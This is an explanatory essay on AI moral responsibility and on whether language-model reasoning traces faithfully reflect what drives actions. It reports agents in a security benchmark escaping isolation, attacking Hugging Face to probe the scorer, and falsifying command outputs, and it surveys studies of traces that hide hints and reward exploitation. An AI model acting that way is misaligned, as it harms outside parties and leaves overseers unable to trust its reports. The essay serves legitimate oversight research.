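# Transparent machine reasoning and the moral responsibility of artificial agents

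## What do responsibility and transparency mean when said of a machine?

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings, selects an action, and then repeats the cycle in the changed surroundings. Examples include chess programs and newer agents that run on language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of text to continue a given piece of it. Many of these newer agents write out a passage of reasoning before they act. When one of them does damage, people read the passage to find out whether the agent meant the harm, foresaw it or overlooked it. People ask the same questions about each other because blame often depends on the answers. With a machine, they must also ask whether it is the kind of thing that can bear responsibility at all, and whether the text it writes accurately describes how it came to act.

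Suppose a small clinic asks such an agent to free up space on a full server. The agent finds a large folder that nobody has opened for two years and deletes it. The folder held the clinic's only copy of some old patient records.

### Causing a loss, paying for it and deserving blame

The agent caused the loss, so it is causally responsible, but very little follows from that about whether it is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but their ignorance may well excuse them from blame. A young child can also cause a disaster without being the sort of agent anyone could rightly blame for it. To call someone morally responsible is to credit them with certain capacities and to treat what they did as an exercise of those capacities.

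Legal liability is also distinct. It concerns who must pay or face a penalty under the law of a particular place, and the law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without finding that anyone behaved badly. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) imagines a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. Whether anyone is liable depends on the country's product liability rules, but Matthias points out that even where nobody is, it still makes sense to ask who is morally responsible for the damage. Legal liability and moral responsibility can also differ in the clinic's case. A court might order the software company to compensate the clinic although no one at the company had been careless, or a contract might protect a reckless company from liability.

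### Three senses of moral responsibility

David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that a full theory of moral responsibility needs three conceptions of it. An action is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own aims or values. An agent is answerable when others can fittingly ask for its reasons, and accountable when others can fittingly blame it, sanction it or ask it to make amends.

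One of Shoemaker's examples is the mother of a serial killer, who judges her son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her care is attributable to her because it shows something deep about who she is. Shoemaker denies that she is answerable for it, because the care does not rest on reasons and so it makes no sense to demand that she justify it. There is also little to hold her accountable for, since she wrongs nobody by loving her son. If she hid him from the police, all three senses of responsibility would plausibly apply. The act would express her attachment, others could ask her why she did it, and the families of his victims could blame her.

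Accountability tends to carry the strictest conditions because it exposes the agent to hostile treatment, which raises a question of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to Gary Watson. In his view, a person whose wretched upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others may have some claim to milder blame, even if their cruelty reflects their own values.

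Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply with the same main title, and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She thinks the mother's care rests on a reason, the history she shares with her son. A mother who had given him up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel it. Smith treats accountability as answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to someone. She concedes that she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement over such cases.

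Smith's test for answerability is useful whoever is right. An agent is answerable for something if a demand to justify it would make sense. "Why are you so short?" fails the test because it can only be answered with causes, not a justification. Asking a thermostat why the heating went off fails for the same reason. A language model agent is a more confusing case, since it will produce a fluent justification on request for nearly anything it has done. But producing a justification does not show that the demand for one made sense, and philosophers disagree about whether such a demand could make sense for any machine. The three terms are worth keeping apart even for a reader who sides with Smith about people, because one can coherently hold that a machine's action expressed its aims and that blaming the machine for it would still be pointless.

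### Causation, knowledge and control

To deserve blame for an outcome, an agent must normally have caused it through its conduct, and must also meet two further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* says most theorists accept both. The agent must have known certain things, such as what it was doing and the moral considerations that applied. It must also have had the right sort of control, which force or coercion would take away. Many philosophers explain control as reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ.

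Under the knowledge condition, ignorance excuses an agent only if the agent is not to blame for being ignorant. The same encyclopedia entry compares two doctors who each give a patient the wrong type of blood, believing it is the right one. One skipped the required second look at the chart because she was hurrying to a golf game. The other did look again, but the chart was wrong because of a rare laboratory error. Both doctors have the same false belief and do the same thing, but how they came to hold that belief plausibly excuses the second doctor and not the first.

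So even if nothing in its records identified the folder as patient data, we would still want to know whether the clinic's agent could have checked, and whether it skipped a check that its instructions called for.

### The responsibility gap

When a machine does harm, people usually look for a person who met these conditions. Matthias writes that, by custom, an operator who runs a machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for what it does, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. Machines that learn upset this arrangement because their behaviour comes to depend on what they meet in use, so neither party can predict or prevent a particular act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarizes his argument as saying that the less people can directly control a technology, the less others can reasonably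 hold them responsible for it. Matthias is concerned with the people, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that the machine cannot be responsible either. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers could not foresee or control the choices of a system that learns, and the officer who sent it did not choose the target. Sparrow argues that the aircraft is not responsible because responsibility implies that punishment would be possible, and punishment requires something that can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are still not responsible for what they do. A responsibility gap, then, exists when a machine causes harm for which no person seems fairly to blame and the machine itself cannot be blamed.

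Some critics think that people can close the responsibility gap by agreement. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. Sparrow worried that holding the officer responsible would punish someone for events beyond their control. That worry has less force when the person accepted responsibility freely, although it remains open whether such a person deserves blame or has only agreed to receive it.

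Matthias's version also needs some adjustment to fit the clinic's agent. The machines in his examples keep learning while in use, whereas developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before anyone uses it. The model is unpredictable mostly because nobody wrote the rules by which it responds and nobody can test it on every text it might receive.

Sparrow stipulates that his aircraft acted with full knowledge and for reasons, such as that guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden. Someone investigating a real system has to find out whether it had reasons and what they were. This is why the written reasoning of language model agents has attracted so much interest.

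### How a language model agent reasons in writing and then acts

A language model is a neural network, made up of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The model takes in text, cut into small pieces, and computes a probability for every piece that might come next. Ordinary software then picks one piece, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so everything the system writes becomes part of the input for what it writes later.

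To turn the model into an agent, developers put another program around it. This program detects text in an agreed format, such as a command to delete a folder, carries out the command on a real computer, and adds the result to the text so that the model can continue. A reasoning trace is the text a system writes while working towards an answer or action, before it gives the result. Developers can get a trace by asking for one in the instructions. They can also train the model to produce one by letting it write at length and rewarding attempts that end in a correct result. This reward depends on the result and need not depend on whether the trace accurately records the computation.

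In the clinic's case, the model might write in its trace that the server is full, this folder is large, nobody has touched it for two years, and removing it would meet the request. It then issues the command, and the surrounding program deletes the folder. The trace could have shaped the command, since it was part of the model's input. But the clinic's request was also part of the input, and the model could have arrived at the same command from the request alone. We can't tell which happened just because the reasoning was written before the command.

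### What people call transparency

Matthias tied the loss of control to a loss of readability. Older expert systems, such as programs for diagnosing engine faults, stored what they knew as explicit rules, and a person could inspect a faulty rule and correct it. A neural network has no such list. What it has learned lies spread across its weights, and in 2004 Matthias held that people could only infer it by trying out inputs and watching the outputs. (He adds that people are in much the same position with one another, since nobody can look into another person's head.)

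A reasoning trace is an output of the network, like the deletion command, and the weights that produced both are no easier to read than before. The trace resembles the list of rules in an older expert system, but those rules generate the system's conclusion, so reading them is reading the mechanism.

A readable trace is still one thing people mean when they call an agent transparent. Another is a stated justification, the system's account of why its answer or action was right, usually written for a reader. If the clinic's manager asks the next morning why the folder had to be deleted, the model writes a new answer from whatever record of the episode is in its input, which may not include the trace. The computation that produces this answer happens after the deletion and played no part in causing it. Some companies also show users a summary instead of the full trace, which puts another text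 between the reader and the event.

Transparency can also mean access to a model's internal computation (its weights and the intermediate values it calculates as it produces text). Anyone who has the model can inspect every one of these numbers, but they are not labeled, and researchers have had only partial success in working out what they represent.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or justification reflects what produced the output. A trace can be readable, sensible and even true without being faithful. Every statement in the clinic agent's trace could be correct, including the date someone last opened the folder, and something missing from the trace could still have led to the deletion.

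### Reasons that justify and reasons that motivate

Most philosophers of action start from a distinction that helps show how a true statement can fail as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates justifying reasons from motivating reasons. A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it, while a motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acted.

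A woman is selling her car because she is behind with the rent. She also hardly drives it, and the gearbox is about to fail, though she does not know this. Both facts are reasons to sell. When a neighbour asks why she is selling, she says that she hardly drives any more, which is true and a good reason to sell, but not her motive. The gearbox could not have been her motive, because she did not know about it. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, makes a similar point about a man who jumps into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice gave him a reason not to jump, but it could not motivate him because he was unaware of it.

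Blame depends a great deal on motivating reasons. As the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed in 1962, people resent an injury done out of contempt in a way that they do not resent the same injury done by accident. A stated justification can give many justifying reasons and omit the motivating one, as the woman's answer to her neighbour did. A reasoning trace can also omit it, though the trace looks like better evidence because the system writes it before acting and often with no particular reader to satisfy. The trace may consist of considerations that favour the action but did not influence it, and its wording may not reveal this.

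## What does visible reasoning add to what an action already shows?

Anyone who distrusts a reasoning trace and sets it aside has to judge from the action alone, and very different motives can lead to the same action.

Suppose a hospital group leaves its purchasing to an artificial agent. The agent moves the group's insulin order from the usual supplier to a cheaper one. The new supplier delivers unreliably to one small clinic, and the clinic runs out of insulin. The purchasing records show the old contract ending, a new order and a saving. They would look the same whichever of these four traces the agent had written before it placed the order:

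- The agent compares prices and never mentions the clinic.
- The agent notes a 30% risk that the clinic will run short and accepts the risk for the sake of the saving.
- The agent writes that the clinic is certain to run short and accepts the shortage for the sake of the saving.
- The agent writes that it wants the shortage, because the group will close a clinic that cannot treat its patients and the agent will then have fewer sites to supply.

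Criminal law has names for these differences. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, defines four mental states with which a person can commit an offence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a teaching text, ranks them, from most to least culpable, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five US states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence.

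| What the agent writes | Mental state | What the Code requires for a harmful result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the clinic | Negligence | The person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but is not |
| A 30% risk of shortage, accepted | Recklessness | The person consciously disregards such a risk |
| A certain shortage, accepted | Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain |
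| A shortage wanted for the sake of closure | Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object |

The matches depend on facts outside the trace. A trace that never mentions the clinic fits negligence only if the agent should have noticed the risk, and the Code requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. If nothing in the agent's instructions or data showed that the clinic depended on this order, leaving the clinic out of the trace is blameless. Accepting a 30% risk is reckless only if the risk was unjustifiable, and it might have been justified if the usual supplier was about to go bankrupt.

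The four states also differ in more than how likely the agent thinks the shortage is. An agent that wants the shortage acts with purpose even if it thinks the shortage unlikely. If the agent regards the shortage as a side effect, the Code treats it as knowing only if it thinks the shortage practically certain.

The Code was written for people and, where relevant, corporations. We can apply its distinctions to the purchasing agent without deciding whether software can be aware of anything or have a conscious object.

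### How an action has to relate to an agent

When we blame the purchasing agent for a shortage, we claim more than that its order caused the shortage. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that responsibility requires an action to stand in the right relation to the agent as well as to a norm. An agent can behave well without being responsible, and responsibility cannot require perfect behaviour, since we hold agents accountable for breaking norms.

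Philosophers disagree about what the right relation is. As Fleig-Goldstein presents him, Donald Davidson holds that the action must arise from the agent's beliefs and desires. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that it must come from a process responsive to reasons. Christine Korsgaard looks for a basis in the agent's normative commitments, the standards it holds itself to.

A trace is useful in a different way on each account. A follower of Davidson would read it as a possible report of what the agent believed and wanted, if the agent has beliefs and wants at all. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the agent would have ordered differently if the clinic's need had been different. The trace may suggest an answer, but running the agent again with different stock figures would be a better test. A follower of Korsgaard would look for signs that the agent holds itself to keeping clinics supplied,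 such as treating a foreseen shortage as a failure to put right.

Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone will be able to identify beliefs and desires inside a language model in the foreseeable future. Partly for that reason, the account relies on commitments and proposes a test of behaviour instead. A system has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it keeps doing as well as its constraints allow when those constraints change. A constraint can be any fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as a small memory or misleading text in its input.

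In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 would correctly answer that 3 + 3 is 6 but might then agree with a user who insisted on 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein treats the false correction as an added constraint and GPT-4's persistence as a sign of a real but limited commitment to rational norms. By contrast, an image generator shows how narrow its commitment is when it apologises for drawing an elephant in a room meant to have none and then draws another.

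We could test the purchasing agent in the same way. Suppose it wrote that it accepted the 30% risk because its budget left no alternative. If it is committed to keeping clinics supplied, a larger budget should lead it to buy from the safer supplier. If it still picks the cheaper supplier, the budget was probably not the reason for its original choice.

Fleig-Goldstein also sorts failures by the constraints that cause them. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. A driver who misses it while worrying about work deserves a ticket but can keep the licence, while repeated drunk driving shows that the person is not competent to drive. For the purchasing agent, comparable explanations might be that the stock figure was false, that the agent could have checked the stock but did not, or that it cannot correct the mistake however often someone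 points it out. A single order does not show which explanation applies, but a trace might if it shows whether the agent looked at the stock figure.

Fleig-Goldstein, however, puts little trust in a system's own statements. A robot may say that it is committed to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against harming people when it is committed to harming them. Its statements are evidence about a hidden state, and later evidence can overturn the conclusions drawn from them. Fleig-Goldstein claims that observed meta-reflection is more secure because meta-reflection is sufficient for a commitment, so observing it establishes that the system has the commitment.

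This security depends on accepting the definition, which is broad. Under it, a smart toaster that orders more bread when the bread box is empty has a weak commitment, and perhaps even a stream that flows around obstacles does. Fleig-Goldstein accepts these results but denies that weak commitments make anything responsible.

Motives are harder to establish. Fleig-Goldstein grants that a system which recycles only to gain people's trust, so that it can deceive them later, is still committed to recycling, though that commitment serves another one. Similarly, the purchasing agent could pursue low prices persistently because cheap suppliers tend to fail the clinic. Watching it find low prices under harder and harder conditions would not reveal this. We would need to see what it does when the cheapest supplier is not the one most likely to cause a shortage, and we would also want to know what it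 wrote.

### Weighing a trace and an action together

A small calculation shows how these two kinds of evidence combine. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real purchasing agent.

The agent could have switched to spend less ("saving") or to cause a shortage that would get the clinic closed ("closure"). An investigator starts by giving each motive a probability of 0.5, then reads the trace and finds only saving mentioned there.

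How much this should change the investigator's mind depends on how often an agent with each motive would write a trace that mentions only saving money. Suppose an agent that wants to save money would write one with probability 0.9, and an agent that wants the clinic closed would do so with probability 0.1. The trace is then nine times as likely to come from an agent that wants to save money, and the probability of that motive rises from 0.50 to 0.90. But if an agent that wants the clinic closed would write the same trace with probability 0.8, the probability of the saving motive rises only to 0.53, because a closure motive would usually be left out of the trace.

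Now the agent receives an offer from another supplier, which is equally cheap and would have kept the clinic stocked. The agent refuses it. An agent that only wanted to save money would have little reason to refuse, though it might do so to avoid the paperwork, so we give the refusal a probability of 0.1 under "saving". Under "closure" we give it 0.9. The investigator multiplies the ratios:

odds of saving against closure = starting odds × (probability of the trace under saving ÷ under closure) × (probability of the refusal under saving ÷ under closure)

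When the trace is informative, the odds of "saving" are 1 × 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50. When the trace is nearly uninformative, the odds are 1 × 1.125 × 1/9 = 0.125, so the probability falls from 0.53 to 0.11.

| Evidence considered | Probability of "saving" if a closure-seeking agent seldom writes only about saving (0.1) | Probability of "saving" if it usually does (0.8) |
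| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither trace nor refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trace only | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Refusal only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trace and refusal | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Without the trace, the refusal would leave the probability of "saving" at 0.10. An informative trace brings the investigator back to even odds, so it makes a large difference even after a suspicious action. The nearly uninformative trace changes the probability by only about one percentage point.

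The multiplication assumes that the trace and the refusal are independent given the motive, meaning that once we know what the agent wanted, knowing what it wrote doesn't further help us predict whether it would refuse the offer. This could easily be false. An agent that kept its wish for closure out of the trace might also avoid a refusal that would reveal it. If the probability of refusing is 0.5 instead of 0.9 among closure-seeking agents that write only about saving, the final figures become 0.64 and 0.18 instead of 0.50 and 0.11.

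An incriminating trace can be strong evidence even when reassuring traces are weak evidence. Suppose an agent that wants closure admits it in writing only 20% of the time, and an agent that wants to save money writes the same admission by mistake 1% of the time. The admission is twenty times as likely to come from an agent that wants closure, so reading it raises the probability that the agent wants closure from 0.50 to about 0.95. If the trace had not mentioned closure, that probability would have changed very little.

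Even if the calculation settled the motive, it would not show how much the agent knew, because "saving" covers the agent that overlooked the clinic, the one that accepted a 30% risk and the one that foresaw a certain shortage. The calculation also assumes a single motive, though an agent might want both the saving and the closure. Finally, it requires figures for how often traces reveal motives. Investigators can estimate these only by experiment, for example by giving a system a known motive and counting how often it appears in the trace.

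### When the reasoning and the act do not match

In the examples so far, the trace explains the order that follows it, whether it makes that order look better or worse. In other cases, the reasoning looks good but the act is bad, or the reverse.

Suppose the purchasing agent checks the clinic's stock records, sees six weeks' supply of insulin listed, and switches suppliers on the reasonable assumption that any delay will be shorter than that. But someone at the clinic mistyped the figure. Judged by the order alone, the agent would look careless. The trace, if it is accurate, excuses the agent by showing that it relied on the wrong figure, much as a patient's chart can excuse a doctor who was misled by a laboratory error.

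If the agent instead writes that the clinic cannot go without insulin and concludes that it should keep the old supplier, but then sends an order that drops that supplier, the trace no longer explains the action. The agent may have filled in the wrong field, or something absent from the trace may have produced the order. Either way, the kind words about the clinic are weak evidence of a kind motive. They can even make the agent look worse, because it can't easily claim ignorance of the clinic's need when that need was in its own text as it sent the order.

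Bad reasoning can also lead to a good result. Suppose the agent switches suppliers hoping for a shortage, but the new supplier proves more reliable and the clinic is better stocked than before. No one has a loss to answer for, and the purchasing records show a success. The trace would still give the hospital group a strong reason to stop using the agent. In terms of attributability, the order expressed a bad aim even though it did no harm.

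Kant's example of a good act without a good motive is a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty brings customers back. The purchasing agent would resemble him if it kept the clinic stocked only because a shortage would trigger an audit. Fleig-Goldstein calls compliance without commitment "mere conformance" and says it deserves no praise. The motive also matters in practice, because an agent that supplies the clinic only to avoid an audit may stop when the audits end.

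Theories of moral worth try to explain which motives earn an agent credit for acting rightly. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two camps. One holds that agents earn credit by doing something because it is right, and the other that they earn it by acting on the features that make it right. Keeping the clinic stocked because patients need insulin would be enough to earn the purchasing agent credit on the second view, but on the first it would have to do so because it is right. Tal and Tierney complain that both camps have concentrated on right actions, although wrong actions have a negative counterpart to moral worth, which they call moral counterworth. They also argue that more than one kind of motivation can affect moral worth. If so, searching the trace for a single decisive motive may miss others that matter.

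Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a well-known problem for judging people by their explicit reasoning. Huck believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but when the moment comes he cannot do it and helps Jim instead. A trace of Huck's reasoning would contain an argument for betraying Jim. Some philosophers think Huck still deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he doesn't recognise this as a moral reason. Others think he is at most blameless, since he never comes to believe that he should help. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* defends Kant's view that only acts done from duty have moral worth, and argues that Huck meets this standard through an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity.

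Huck's defenders all credit him with something that his explicit reasoning leaves out. If they are right, a bad argument in a reasoning trace does not prove that a good act had a bad motive. We would still need some evidence of the better motive, and the novel provides plenty in Huck's case.

### Motive in the attack on Hugging Face

Investigators of a July 2026 incident had many traces and actions to compare. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks in which an agent must break into a supplied program through a particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

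METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why the agents acted as they did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning traces and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

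Agents taking a test broke into a company hosting related data, and METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Someone who knew only about the break-in would probably guess that the agents wanted the answers.

Part of the evidence came from what the agents wrote. METR used AI agents to label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could receive several labels. According to these labels, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other attempts, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their fellow agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, the labelling system chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. METR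 thought that these two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want the records in order to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

The agents' earlier actions also fit METR's conclusion. They had worked out how to produce the string of data that served as proof of a solved task, so they had little need to steal it. They didn't rely on it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. Without the traces and messages, it would be very hard to understand why agents that could already produce the string attacked another company. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for others,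 which is hard to explain by a wish to pass their own test.

The traces are also evidence of what the agents knew. METR found that agents often wrote that their conduct was outside their task, and found none that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of it. One agent acknowledged this but gave reasons to go on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents drew back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried. If the traces are accurate, most of these agents cannot be excused as having mistaken the attack for part of the test.

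METR had serious reservations about its evidence. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and they did not have time to inspect the labels for motive in detail. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent disguised a malicious change to a Hugging Face project with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make this clear. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

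OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it let METR quote only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The record of actions was not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified what a command appeared to do or return. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. An investigator who distrusts a reasoning trace may therefore have similar trouble trusting the action log.

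The agents showed much less interest in altering their reasoning. They seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it, and METR was unsure why. This is some reason to think they were not writing to mislead the scorer. If so, their reasoning would be better evidence of their motives than the reasoning of an agent trying to look good.

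## Does the reasoning a system writes out produce what it does?

An agent can misdescribe how it came to act in its written trace without trying to mislead anyone. Experiments can measure how often this happens, a figure missing from the investigator's calculation about the insulin order.

Experimenters can run the same model again with one thing changed, which investigators of a past incident often can't do. They can change the input, change the trace, look inside the model, or ask an observer to predict from the trace what the model will do with a different input. These tests don't all measure the same thing, because a trace can help cause an action but leave out the most important cause, or describe the causes accurately without being one of them.

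### Planting a hint

Suppose the purchasing agent's input includes an email in which a manager says he likes the cheaper supplier. If the agent switches suppliers when it has the email and keeps the old one when it doesn't, the email made the difference, and we can check whether the trace mentions it. (Models pick their words partly at random, so one run of each kind is not enough.)

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning trace reports what influenced its answer by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They keep the cases in which the model changes its answer to the hinted one, then count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint. A low count shows that traces often omit a known influence. Even if the count is high, the traces may be incomplete, since a trace can mention the hint and omit an influence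 that the researchers didn't plant.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its "chain of thought", the usual name in this literature for a reasoning trace. The same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces short and inserted mistakes into them. They found that the answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

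In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic then used six types of hint to test models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

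Luck may distort such figures. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included a hint, the model would have appeared to use it for those 16 answers without disclosing it. Anthropic's later work adjusts for guessing, but METR doubts that the adjustment fully accounts for guesses made after a model has ruled out one or two options.

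Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Models acknowledged a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, but a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

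The rates also depend on how researchers score the traces. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for the professor hints some methods agreed barely more often than chance. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rate for one kind of influence may therefore be a very poor guide to the rate for another.

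Most users read only the answer that follows the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the trace with the answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, searching both for words connected with the hint.

| | Answer contains a hint word | Answer contains none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace contains a hint word | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace contains none | 0.5% | 11.8% |

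In more than half of the cases, the trace contained a hint word and the answer did not. The proportion varied from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word. The search was crude because it counted ordinary words such as "pattern" and "source", which a model might use without referring to the hint, and it missed paraphrases. Even so, the trace is a better choice than the answer for someone who can read only one.

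Mentioning an influence is also different from stating a decision to act on it. The purchasing agent could note that the manager likes the cheaper supplier and then argue as though only price mattered. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, counted only traces that stated an intention to tailor the answer to someone's preference. They tested 15 open-weight models on 5,100 cases. In one case, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. Information about the person's preference came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a program that fetches emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

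All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool and when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This is a problem for anyone investigating the purchasing agent, which would get most of its information through tools and much of it from raw emails and records. The study counted any answer that matched the preference, so some matches could be coincidences, even though Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the same model took no firm position without the information.

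A model's written reasoning can look suspicious even when nobody has planted anything in the prompt to bias its answer. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and separately whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Something other than the comparison probably made the model favour "yes", and a reader could not tell what it was from either argument.

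### Cutting or replacing the trace

An experimenter can also change the trace instead of the question and see whether the answer changes. If we delete the purchasing agent's price comparison and the agent still places the same order, it did not need that text on this occasion. If it places a different order, the text had some effect, though not necessarily because of what it meant. The model might also behave oddly because a trace with a gap is unlike anything in its training data.

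In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small models on traces that did not mention a hint, replacing each whole trace with three dots. With the professor hint, this changed roughly 20% to 40% of the answers from Llama-3.2-3B and generally fewer than 20% of those from the other two models, so most answers stayed the same.

They also separated two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. The model may respond to the hint directly when it answers, or the hint may alter the trace, which then alters the answer. Let p(question, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it has that question and that trace. Averaged over many questions:

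direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, trace written with hint) − p(original question, original trace)

In an invented example, the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it has the original question and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises this to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Using the original question with the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30.

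With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task, although none of these traces mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when a data field contained the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the right option.

So a hint can change an argument without appearing in it. The manager's email might lead the purchasing agent to write a glowing paragraph about the cheaper supplier's reliability, and that paragraph might lead the agent to order from that supplier. The trace would then be a cause of the order, but an investigator could read all of it without learning about the email.

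### Reading the answer from internal activity

A model may also settle on an answer before that answer appears in its trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by training probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from the numbers it computes as it writes. They compared the probes with two other methods. In one, they stopped the model partway through the trace and made it answer immediately. In the other, they had a second language model read the unfinished trace and report whether it had indicated an answer yet.

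Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly call for recall, the probes predicted the final answer accurately from early in the trace, well before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader gained accuracy over the trace, where 0 means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

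On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe's first prediction from the model's internal activity was an answer that would have been right for Python 2. The prediction changed at about the point in the trace where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

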